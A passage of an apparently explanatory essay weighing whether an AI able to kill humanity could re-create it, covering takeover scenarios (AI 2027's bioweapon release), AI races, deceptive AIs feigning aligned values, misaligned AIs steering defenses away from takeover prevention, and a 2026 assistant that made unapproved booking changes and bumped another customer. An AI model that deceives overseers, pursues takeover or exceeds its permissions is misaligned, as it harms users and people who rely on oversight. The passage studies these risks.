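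Greenblatt describes a less dramatic failure, in which an AI might slightly prefer that humans survive, and know this, but never get around to protecting them. Human organizations are bad at pursuing minor goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals cost little. For example, most companies would rather not kill the birds that fly into their windows, but most have done nothing about it. Greenblatt thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely for an AI capable of running a vast industrial expansion.

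An accident would probably not kill everyone. An AI that released a pathogen by mistake would have no reason to hunt down the communities that escaped it, and might try to help them. To cause extinction, a mistake would have to change conditions across the whole planet or set off something that kept spreading without further direction, such as machines that copy themselves. Few mistakes would do either. An AI that controlled the world's industry would have more opportunities to make such a mistake than any human institution has had, but an accident still seems a less likely cause of extinction than an expansion that the AI doesn't want to stop.

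### Wars and races

Several AI systems could together cause a disaster that none of them would have chosen. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from fighting each other. Their armies become fleets of tens of millions of drones, which only AI can direct fast enough. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program "red lines" into these fleets, and crossing one sets off an automatic attack. One day a counterattack crosses another red line, which triggers a larger response, and the conflict keeps escalating. Leaders find the process hard to reverse and fear looking weak if they try. The machines can keep fighting even as the people they were meant to defend die out.

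Wars usually end when one side can no longer supply or replace its soldiers, or loses the will to go on. Self-sufficient drone armies would remove some of these limits, so a war between them could last longer and do more damage than any in history. But the drones would be fighting each other, and people far from anything worth attacking would have a fair chance of surviving, as they would in a nuclear war. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the war kills "almost all humans". It probably wouldn't kill everyone unless the fighting ruined the planet's climate or air.

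Greenblatt describes an industrial race without fighting, in which several AIs expand as fast as they can and have no way to make agreements that hold. Each might be willing to spare humans if it lost nothing by doing so. An AI with no rivals could slow down a little for our sake and lose very little, but in a race it would lose ground to any rival that didn't slow down. If every competitor's industry doubled every six months, one that paused for a month would end up about 11% smaller than the others, and it would stay behind for as long as they all grew at the same rate. Greenblatt adds that if even one AI with some power wants to expand quickly, a fast expansion will happen unless the others coordinate with it or fight it.

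People get into similar trouble without AI. Fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks that every captain wanted to preserve, because a captain who held back would only have left more fish for the others. Captains can sometimes agree on quotas, and superintelligent AIs might be much better than people at reaching and enforcing agreements. If they are, a race is less likely to end in extinction, though an agreement among AIs protects people only if at least some of the AIs aim to protect people.

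### Would a superintelligence be so foolish?

A well-known objection to this comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Pinker considers stories in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing a goal too literally. For example, an AI told to keep the water level behind a dam steady floods a town, and one told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they imagine an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still wrecks the world through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

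Pinker also thinks the stories need absurdly careless humans who give an untested machine control of the world. Engineers develop technology gradually and learn from accidents, which is one reason deaths in industry, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post that largely agrees with him, quotes a later, harsher statement in which he accuses people worried about AI of piling up "one dubious assumption after another".

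The usual reply is that understanding what people want is not the same as caring about it. A con artist has to understand what victims want in order to cheat them. People understand that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. Likewise, an AI might know that nobody wanted the town flooded and flood it anyway, because training left it caring about the water level and not about the town. Pinker accepts the premise of this reply when he argues that a superintelligence would have no built-in urge to dominate, writing that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." The same reasoning implies that intelligence wouldn't give an AI a wish to spare people.

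The reply shows that a brilliant AI could be indifferent to people. Whether real ones will be depends on training, and Pinker's side has better arguments on that point than the charge of self-refutation. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that AI systems trained on photographs learn very accurately what faces look like. Image generators hardly ever leave out the nose, for example. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, its values may be close enough to ours to be safe. Grace also argues that a useful AI need not pursue any goal single-mindedly, and that one with short-term goals has little reason to reshape the world. Similarly, someone who only wants to win the current chess game should not spend time acquiring resources to become a better player.

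Grace names a possible exception, an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want until it is free to act. Its real values could be almost anything, and it would pass the tests Pinker relies on. The safety record Pinker cites came from studying accidents and changing the rules afterward, which is impossible after an accident that kills everyone.

Pinker's objection is therefore strong against the scenario in which an AI destroys humanity because it misread an instruction. It has little force against industrial expansion, where the AI foresees the deaths and accepts them. It also doesn't apply to a race, since every competitor could understand human wishes perfectly and still not dare to slow down.

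A superintelligence could still make other kinds of blunder. It would make fewer mistakes than people do, but it would also attempt things nobody had tried before. Pinker himself argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, not from running an algorithm faster. If so, even a very intelligent system will sometimes have to act before it can know the result.

### AI agents that did unintended harm in 2026

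Small accidents of this kind already happen. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the change. A month earlier, the agency had described a more serious case. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models when they accessed Hugging Face, an online platform that AI researchers use to share their work.

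In both cases the systems were pursuing a task that people had given them, and there is no sign that they aimed to hurt anyone. The gym case is mild evidence against Pinker's claim that a capable system will interpret its instructions sensibly, since few people who ask for a place in a class want it at another customer's expense. But we can't tell from the incident whether the assistant failed to understand this or understood it and gave it no weight, and that distinction is central to the dispute.

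Neither case is much evidence about extinction. The harm was a lost place in a queue and unauthorized access to a company's systems. Both times, people could notice the problem, report it and change how they use such agents, which is the kind of learning from accidents that Pinker expects. An AI would need far more power to cause extinction by accident, and people would have to be unable to correct it.

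## Why might destroying be easier than building?

Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) points out that a vase takes months to make and an instant to smash with a soccer ball. Supporters of the asymmetry claim think humanity is like the vase, and that killing everyone would take much less capability than making people again. Two arguments for this don't depend on any particular weapon or laboratory technique. One is that very few of the possible arrangements of matter are alive. The other is that a working system needs all its parts, so a single fault can stop it. Both arguments fit one human being well, but they fit humanity less well because it consists of billions of people who heal, move and have children.

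### Most arrangements of matter are not alive

If someone shuffled the atoms of a human body at random, the result would almost certainly be dead. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* that there are "vastly more ways of being dead" than of being alive (quoted in Today in Science History). An attacker can kill with a fire, a fall or a bullet without being careful or knowing any physiology, because nearly any large, random change to a body harms it. Someone assembling a person atom by atom would have to produce one of the rare arrangements that are alive.

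Physicists measure this kind of rarity with entropy. For example, 32 identical checkers can be arranged on the 64 squares of a board in about 1.8 billion billion ways, and only one of them fills the top half. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann called each exact layout a microstate and the overall pattern a macrostate. The more microstates produce a pattern, the higher its entropy, so "scattered all over" has much higher entropy than "top half full." If you keep moving checkers at random, a tidy board soon looks scattered and practically never becomes tidy again. Atoms behave the same way. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system tends to rise and practically never falls.

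This law allows rebuilding because it applies only to total entropy. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it and raises the entropy of the kitchen by more. Earth is not isolated either. It takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space, so anything that creates order here can compensate by giving off heat.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, estimated how much heat a bacterium has to give off to copy itself. The estimate starts from a general inequality:

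heat released + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(1/p)

The heat is in units of thermal energy, the typical energy of a jiggling molecule, and p is the chance that the process runs backward, with one of the two bacteria turning back into the food it grew from within one division time. The smaller p is, the more heat the bacterium must release. England estimated p from the time protein bonds take to break by themselves, about 600 years, compared with 20 minutes for a cell to divide.

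For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the tiny chance of reversal accounts for about 75 units of the minimum heat released per protein bond. Putting the molecules in order adds at most 10. The real bacterium releases about 220 units, less than three times the minimum. On these figures, most of the minimum heat comes from making something that won't quickly fall apart, rather than from creating order.

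The numbers are uncertain because *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) disputes the standard reading of England's result. It argues that no replicator can both grow and decay back into its ingredients in the simple way that reading requires. But the dispute is only about how much heat copying must produce. Physics clearly permits copying, since bacteria do it all the time.

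A human body doesn't take much energy to make either. A pregnancy requires an extra 360 to 370 megajoules, or about 100 kilowatt-hours, according to *Sex Differences in Energy Metabolism Need to Be Considered with Lifestyle Modifications*. 8.2 billion pregnancies would therefore require about 3 exajoules, less than two days of humanity's current energy use. If each child then ate 1,800 kilocalories a day until the age of 18, the food would contain about 400 exajoules, or about eight months of current energy use. Producing the food would take more energy than it contains, but an AI that controlled the world's industry would have plenty of energy.

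The counting argument has another gap, because the ratio of dead arrangements to living ones matters only to someone who builds at random. Women give birth to roughly 130 million babies a year without anyone searching through arrangements of atoms, because human cells already contain the instructions and the machinery to carry them out. While that machinery exists, making people is so easy that many pregnancies are unplanned, and it becomes hard only when the machinery or the instructions are gone.

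### Energy cannot replace lost information

Entropy is also a measure of missing information, as the physicist Binney (2026) puts it, and this second meaning matters more here. You know where every checker is when they are all in the top half of the board, but if you know only that they are scattered, you know almost nothing about where any particular one is.

Rebuilding something specific requires knowing what it was. Suppose a passage of only 100 letters is missing from a DNA sequence, and no copy or related sequence survives. DNA has four letters, so the number of possible passages is

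4^100 ≈ 1.6 × 10^60.

Lost information is a firmer barrier to rebuilding than thermodynamics, because a power plant can supply the energy to write any of these passages but not the information needed to choose the right one.

How much harder it is to rebuild something than to destroy it depends on what the builder wants. Many different DNA sequences produce a healthy human, as the variety of people shows, so a builder who wants *a* person can use any of them. Every living person also carries a copy of the human genome, and computers store many more. Someone who wants a particular dead person back, with that person's memories, needs information that may have existed only in one brain. Restoring a language that only two elderly sisters still spoke poses the same problem. Destroying the last copy of something takes no more skill than destroying any other copy, but even the most skilled builder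 may be unable to recover it.

A superintelligence could probably recover some information that people would consider lost. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that entropy depends on what an observer knows and can measure. Quanta Magazine illustrates this with two gases that look identical until a scientist discovers a way to tell them apart. A computer of unlimited power that tracked every particle in the universe would never lose any information. On that view, the smoke, ash and heat from a burned letter still contain the information needed to reconstruct its text.

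No real system has unlimited power, and measuring and storing information produces entropy. Some of the evidence is also lost to space. Heat radiation from a fire can escape Earth at the speed of light, so an AI that began looking for it a day later could never catch up. An AI could do much better than a human detective at working from bones, letters and recordings, but it could not count on finding everything.

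### One fault can be enough

The step-counting argument starts from the fact that complex systems need many things to go right. If building something takes 100 steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole project succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Someone who wants a project to fail only has to spoil one essential step. Much of the human body is like this. A person with a healthy heart, brain and lungs will still die if the liver fails.

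| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Large projects can succeed despite the odds in the table. A modern computer chip takes about a thousand manufacturing steps, and factories turn out chips by the million by making each step extremely reliable, checking the work and throwing away the failures. If a builder can detect a failed step and repeat it once, the chance of failing that step falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. A builder can also start the whole project again. With a 37% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success.

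The number of steps matters less than whether the builder can notice mistakes and try again. A long series of steps is a serious obstacle when each attempt uses up something irreplaceable, such as the last stored human cells, or when a mistake stays hidden for years, as it might if a child grew up healthy but infertile. Otherwise, a patient builder can overcome it.

A would-be destroyer of humanity faces a long list of steps too. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of protection that a threat must get through:

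- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, for example by catching terrorists before they release an engineered virus.
- Response stops it from becoming global. Quarantines and vaccines might contain the virus in one region.
- Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Some people live in isolation for months at a time or have years of stored food.

If a threat had a 10% chance of getting through each of three layers, its chance of causing extinction would be 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. *Defense in depth*, a wiki entry on the same idea, explains that because the chances multiply, halving any one of them, large or small, halves the total risk.

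Like RAND's four requirements, these layers aren't independent for an intelligent attacker. An AI clever enough to hide its plans from the authorities would probably also be good at confusing the response. If it had a 10% chance of getting past prevention but then a 50% chance at each later layer, its total chance would be 2.5%, which is 25 times what it would be with a 10% chance at every layer. It could also try again if nobody noticed a failed first attempt. If people did notice, they would be better prepared for the second.

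### Humanity has billions of spare copies

Engineers say a system is in series if it fails when any part fails, like a string of old Christmas lights, and in parallel if it fails only when every part does, like the lighting in a house with ten lamps on separate circuits. The step-counting argument treats humanity as a system in series, but the species as a whole is much more like a system in parallel.

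This reverses the arithmetic, because the destroyer now has to get everything right. In the earlier model of isolated groups, a catastrophe with a 99% chance of killing each of 100 groups had only a 37% chance of killing them all, the same odds the builder faced with 100 steps.

Unlike a vase, a population can also replace what it loses. A colony of *E. coli* that loses half its cells can make up the loss in 20 minutes if it has enough food. Humans are much slower, but a population that fell by half and then grew by 1% a year would be back to its old size in about 70 years. The species could therefore recover from a disaster that killed 99% of humanity, although the deaths themselves would be permanent.

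Redundancy is the best general reply to the asymmetry claim, but it addresses only half of it. Redundancy raises D, the capability needed to kill everyone, without lowering R, the capability needed to re-create humanity, because after extinction no spare copies are left. If survivors can repopulate the planet, extinction is hard to achieve, but that isn't evidence that anyone could reverse it. An enormous R could still far exceed D, even if D is higher than expected.

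Redundancy protects people when the copies fail for different reasons. A company that keeps three backups of its records in one building effectively has one backup if the building burns down. Humanity has several weaknesses of this kind:

- Everyone depends on the same atmosphere.
- Human bodies are very similar. Some biologists warn about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize them in people everywhere, and in many other species.
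- Distant cities may rely on the same software, fertilizer suppliers or power equipment, and one failure could disable them all.
- If many countries let one AI system run their police and armies, its betrayal would disarm all of them at once.

Shared weaknesses matter especially against an intelligent adversary, because it would look for them. An earthquake would only by chance strike the point where two supposedly separate power lines cross. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have no reason to attack thousands of communities one by one if it could find something they all depended on. People can also look for shared weaknesses, so the danger depends partly on whether they fix them before an attacker exploits them.

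### Does technology favor attackers?

A species with billions of members could still become fragile if its inventions generally helped attackers more than defenders. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has never drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He also notes that people can't un-invent a technology.

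The main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Banning the research would draw attention to the secret, and governments could never collect all the glass. Sooner or later a few people would start blowing up cities, whether out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

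Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. "Devastation" means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction, so the main hypothesis could be true even if no technology could kill everyone. Bostrom also mentions a version about existential catastrophe.

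Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was skeptical of the related idea that technology is already making it easier for small groups to do great harm. He had not seen anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or any of the other usual examples. The lack of such data is a good reason to distrust confident claims of a trend, but it is weaker evidence against black balls, because a single unprecedented invention needn't follow a trend.

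In a 2025 talk on superintelligence, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that deep understanding of nature brings destructive power with it. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics and much of modern medicine possible, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons, and they could not have learned only the safe parts. A superintelligence that searched for useful truths would therefore find dangerous ones too, perhaps including what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. If one exists, making an AI obey its users would not remove the danger, because some users would ask for the recipe.

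Deep understanding helps builders too. Biologists who know how a virus enters a cell can use that knowledge to design a drug that keeps it out. Nielsen would reply that nothing guarantees equal progress on both sides. For example, eighty years of research have not produced a reliable defense against a large nuclear missile attack. So Nielsen's argument is a good reason to expect more powerful weapons, but it doesn't show that defenses will generally fall behind.

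### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that in ground invasions and certain cyberattacks, growth in both sides' strength helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cyberattack model is the simpler of the two. A computer system contains N flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them and the defender finds and fixes *d* of them, each at random. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

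a × (N − d) ÷ N

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides have found only a few software flaws, they tend to have found different ones, so extra effort helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to exploit. Ground invasions follow the same pattern. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line that the enemy can break through, but a large enough army can hold the whole front. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real programmers constantly do.

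Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, and the defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. At lower investment, there must be gaps for the attacker to exploit. The attacker must also achieve something by breaking through at any single point, and almost nothing if every point holds.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, then an attack with 10 missiles gets one through on average. An attack with 1,000 gets 100 through, even though the defender has also fired 100 times as many interceptors. The defender can't make up the difference by firing many more at once, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. As both sides invest more, the attacker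 therefore keeps gaining the advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, although these are among the most important for extinction. In their models, an attack also succeeds if it breaks through at even one point. Causing extinction is much harder, because the attacker has to reach people everywhere. A contagious disease reduces this difficulty, because an infection in one city can spread to others by itself. Whether defenders could stop it depends on how much protection they have installed beforehand.

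### Could defenders use the same technology?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has a version in which everyone dies. In mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains for future study or revival.

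In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the AI godlike powers while human defenses stay roughly as they are now. People in the same scenario can expect cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he argues that a world with that much medical skill should be able to defend itself against germs. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

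Buterin gives some rough numbers for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter. Instant tests that tell infected people to stay home might cut it to a third of that, and a simple boost to the immune system in the airways might divide it by 1.5. Together these reduce transmission by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, a typical estimate of that number is 15 in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink. The calculation assumes that the measures don't overlap and that almost everyone uses them. Buterin acknowledges that it also leaves out mirror life and mosquito-sized killer drones. Neither would give the AI such a sudden, clean victory.

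Even imperfect defenses might deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would risk losing that position if an attack partly failed. But Buterin's case holds only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their defenses at once, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

The replies mostly dispute these conditions. In *AI 2027*, people never learn to make AIs loyal to anyone, and the companies and governments in charge trust misaligned AIs. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) argues that such AIs could put money into many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop a takeover, and that people wouldn't agree that this was suspicious. He adds that well-behaved AIs six months behind the leader would probably lose to it. In the same discussion,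 Tom Davidson replies that six months matters little when physical infrastructure takes years to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people build defenses in time, and asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

Kokotajlo and Buterin agree more than their exchange suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario and that a rival, well-behaved AI could in principle foil any particular attack. Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. They mainly disagree about how likely such a lead is. Buterin shows that a world able to make such weapons would probably also know how to stop them, but people would still need to install the defenses before the attack, using machines that the attacker didn't control.

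### Attack and defense, killing and healing, destroying and re-creating

The builder or defender has different things to work with in each of these pairs, so conclusions about one don't follow from facts about another, though people often argue as if they do. For example, if offense beats defense, it doesn't follow that extinction would be irreversible. Nor does rapid progress in medicine mean that a superintelligence could bring humanity back.

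| Comparison | Condition of the victims | What helps the defender or builder | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defense | Unharmed | Healthy people, working industry and time to prepare | An opponent who looks for gaps |
| Killing and healing | Injured or sick | The body's own ability to repair itself | The patient may die first |
| Destroying and re-creating | All dead | Whatever cells, records and machines survive | Missing information, and no living humans to bear or raise children |

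The ability to heal people is a particularly poor guide to the ability to re-create them. When a surgeon sets a broken leg, the patient's cells make the new bone, following instructions they already have. Similarly, a vaccine trains an immune system that the patient already has. An AI could therefore be able to cure every known disease and still not know how to create a human being.

Re-creating humans would be easier than defending or healing them in one respect, because it could be done slowly. A defender has to be ready before the attack, and a doctor may have only minutes, but an AI that wanted to bring humans back could take ten thousand years and fail many times. Nobody would be trying to stop it, except perhaps a rival AI. As long as the surviving materials and records lasted, it could retry any step that failed, so the number of steps is a weak argument that it wouldn't succeed.

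The comparisons can also point in opposite directions. A library of unique manuscripts with thick stone walls, guards and an excellent sprinkler system would be extremely hard to burn down, so defense has the advantage. But if an arsonist succeeded, even the best scholars in the world could not rewrite books that nobody had copied. A wooden shed full of cheap paperbacks would be easy to burn down, but the books would also be easy to replace as long as bookshops still had copies.

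## Does the power to kill everyone imply the power to re-create them?

People who believe the symmetry claim rarely spell out why the power to destroy humanity should bring the power to re-create it. Their reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Killing every human being requires mastery of biology, robotics and industry.
2. Mastery of biology, robotics and industry is enough to make new human beings.
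3. Therefore, any system that can kill every human being can also make new ones.

The argument is valid as long as "mastery" means the same thing in both premises. It is also somewhat intuitive, because an AI able to reach every refuge on Earth would have abilities no government has today, and it would be strange if none of those abilities helped it make people.

But the argument probably uses "mastery" in two senses. In the premise about killing, it can only mean whatever skill the killing takes, which might be knowing how to disrupt one process in the human body. That isn't enough to make a human, which requires knowing how the whole of development works, from a single cell to an adult.

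Some routes to extinction require hardly any knowledge of biology. In RAND's greenhouse gas scenario, the AI has to run chemical plants and hide what they make. In the waste heat scenario, it only has to keep building factories. It wouldn't learn anything about embryos from either. The premise about making humans is also incomplete, because even an AI with a perfect understanding of human biology would still need a copy of the human genome and either living cells or a way to build them.

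Sailors and the animals they brought with them wiped out the dodo in the 1600s, long before anyone knew what a gene was, so the power to destroy a species doesn't always come with the power to re-create it. Defenders of the symmetry claim can fairly reply that humans are harder to wipe out, because they live almost everywhere and can fight back, while dodos lived on one island and couldn't. The claim could still be true of humans, but the argument for it has to depend on how hard they are to kill.

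### What unlimited time would change

The claim is much stronger if the AI can learn to re-create humans after it kills them. Suppose a superintelligence survives the extinction, keeps improving and has unlimited time. Making humans is physically possible, since human bodies do it every day, so the superintelligence should eventually work out how.

In the earlier notation, D is the least capability needed to kill everyone and R is the least needed to re-create humanity. This stronger argument doesn't require R ≤ D. The AI's capability only has to pass R at some point, which leaves three cases:

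| Case | What the AI could do | How final extinction would be |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding needs no more capability than destroying | Re-create humans from the start | Final only if the AI never chooses to do it |
| Rebuilding needs more, and the AI later gets there | Nothing at first, then re-create humans after years or millennia | Provisional for the species, if the AI lasts and chooses to do it |
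| Rebuilding needs more, and the AI stalls or breaks down first | Never re-create humans | Final, whatever the AI wanted |

If an AI that can kill everyone gains the ability to re-create humans only later, the symmetry claim is false as stated. Most of what its supporters want to show still holds, because extinction isn't permanent if humans are re-created a thousand years later. Showing that an AI couldn't re-create humans immediately is therefore a weak argument that nobody ever could. It is hard to tell in advance whether a particular AI would eventually gain this ability, since those that would and those that wouldn't would look the same on the day they killed everyone.

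"Unlimited time" is also a strong assumption about reliability. If an AI has a 0.1% chance of permanently breaking down each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand. It might improve these odds by making itself more robust over time. If its yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every century, it has about a 13% chance of lasting forever. With a starting risk of 0.1%, that chance is about 82%. Most of the danger comes early, when the AI has just lost the people who used to maintain its equipment.

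An AI could also stop improving without breaking down. A system trying to preserve its present aims has a reason not to build a smarter successor, because the successor might not share them. A system might also already be good enough at everything its aims require. If its only aim is to run factories, it could become extraordinarily good at that and learn nothing more about human development.

Meanwhile, R can rise, because frozen cells thaw when the power fails and storage drives decay. If an AI took five hundred years to reach today's R, the cells its method relied on might have been useless for centuries. It would then have to build cells from scratch, which takes more capability. So the AI has to improve faster than the materials deteriorate, unless it preserves them from the beginning.

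### What a destroyer needs to outlive humanity

The best support for the symmetry claim is RAND's fourth requirement, that an AI trying to cause human extinction must be able to keep operating without people until it has killed the last survivors. In the long run, it would have to make its own chips and run its own power plants.

An AI that killed everyone wouldn't urgently need to make new chips. If it started with 10 million chips and 5% failed each year, about 59,000 would still work after a century and about 350 after two. An AI with a large stockpile could outlast the last human by decades without a chip factory, but not by thousands of years. Any AI that did last that long would have mines, refineries, precise machine tools and robots to repair all of them.

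Much of this equipment would also be useful for making people. A chip industry and a laboratory that grew human embryos would both need sterile rooms, very pure chemicals and steady electricity. But the equipment wouldn't supply the biological knowledge. An AI that can etch patterns a few billionths of a meter wide still might not know what an embryo needs in its third week. The fourth requirement therefore makes it more likely that a deliberate destroyer could eventually re-create humans, but it doesn't show that R ≤ D.

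The requirement also applies only to an AI that has to keep acting until everyone is dead. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that the most potent greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI released enough of them and then broke down the next day, the planet would keep heating, and nobody could wait it out. The AI would need to keep its chemical plants running until it had made enough gas, but it could stop working before people died out. This seems to conflict with RAND's conclusion that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail.

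A careless or self-destructive system could do the same. Levin gives the example of an erratic AI that tries to kill everyone even at great harm to itself. Such an AI would be poorly suited to rebuilding anything. The symmetry claim is strongest when the destroyer is as stable as possible, but an unstable one might be more likely to cause extinction. It would also leave worse conditions behind. Any later system trying to bring humans back to an overheated Earth would have to cool the planet first or house people in sealed shelters.

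### Mirror-image bacteria

If any danger supports the symmetry claim, it should be mirror-image bacteria, because nobody could create them without first learning to build a cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which contain the same atoms but are reflections of each other. Natural bacteria have right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. According to The Scientist, a mirror bacterium would have the reverse.

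The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts that an international group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* in December 2024. They worried that immune systems and natural predators, which evolved to deal with molecules of the usual handedness, might not stop bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), warns that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems from a small initial population. It adds that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

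Mirror organisms were still hypothetical in November 2026, when Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect them. Kalra and colleagues cite expert estimates that they could exist within the next few decades. Researchers didn't always see them as a threat. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two universities nearly $4 million in grants for work toward mirror cells. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* cites the biologist Kate Adamala as saying that almost everyone in the small field who had been interested in making such cells has since agreed not to.

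The same article reported in September 2025 that nobody could yet build a cell of either handedness from scratch. Adamala's laboratory came much closer within a year. *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) described a cell assembled by Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota. The cell, called "SpudCell", has ordinary handedness. *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch* (Henderson, 2026) reports that it can grow, copy its genome and divide, and that different variants compete with each other. Adamala said this proves that growth and replication need no "mysterious magical spark".

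SpudCell is still some way from a bacterium. Youmshajekian (2026) reports in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* that it needs a lot of outside help and breaks down after about five generations. Its ribosomes, the molecular machines that read genetic instructions and make proteins, may be part of the cause. Saey (2026), in *No, the 'first synthetic life' isn't alive*, calls SpudCell a step toward synthetic life. A mirror bacterium would have to keep going in the wild without anyone feeding it, which SpudCell can't do.

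An AI that made one would therefore be an expert at building cells. This supports the premise that killing everyone takes mastery of biology, at least for this method. It supports the rest of the argument less well, for three reasons.

- Bacteria are far simpler than human cells, and a human being is trillions of cells in a precise arrangement. The destroyer can use the simplest cell that works, while the rebuilder needs one of the most complicated.
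- The destroyer has to succeed only once, because bacteria multiply by themselves. People multiply too, but the first generation would need years of care.
- The bacteria would still be there afterward. New humans would need sealed homes or an immune system that could fight mirror bacteria, so this way of killing people would also make it harder to bring them back.

Building a mirror bacterium might be harder than re-creating humans in one situation. If healthy frozen embryos survived, along with the means to grow them, nobody would have to build a cell to re-create humans. The symmetry claim would then hold as much because the embryos had been preserved as because the AI was intelligent.

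### AI-designed viruses

Viruses are better evidence for the asymmetry claim. A virus is little more than a set of genetic instructions in a shell. It can't reproduce by itself, so it enters a living cell and uses the cell's machinery.

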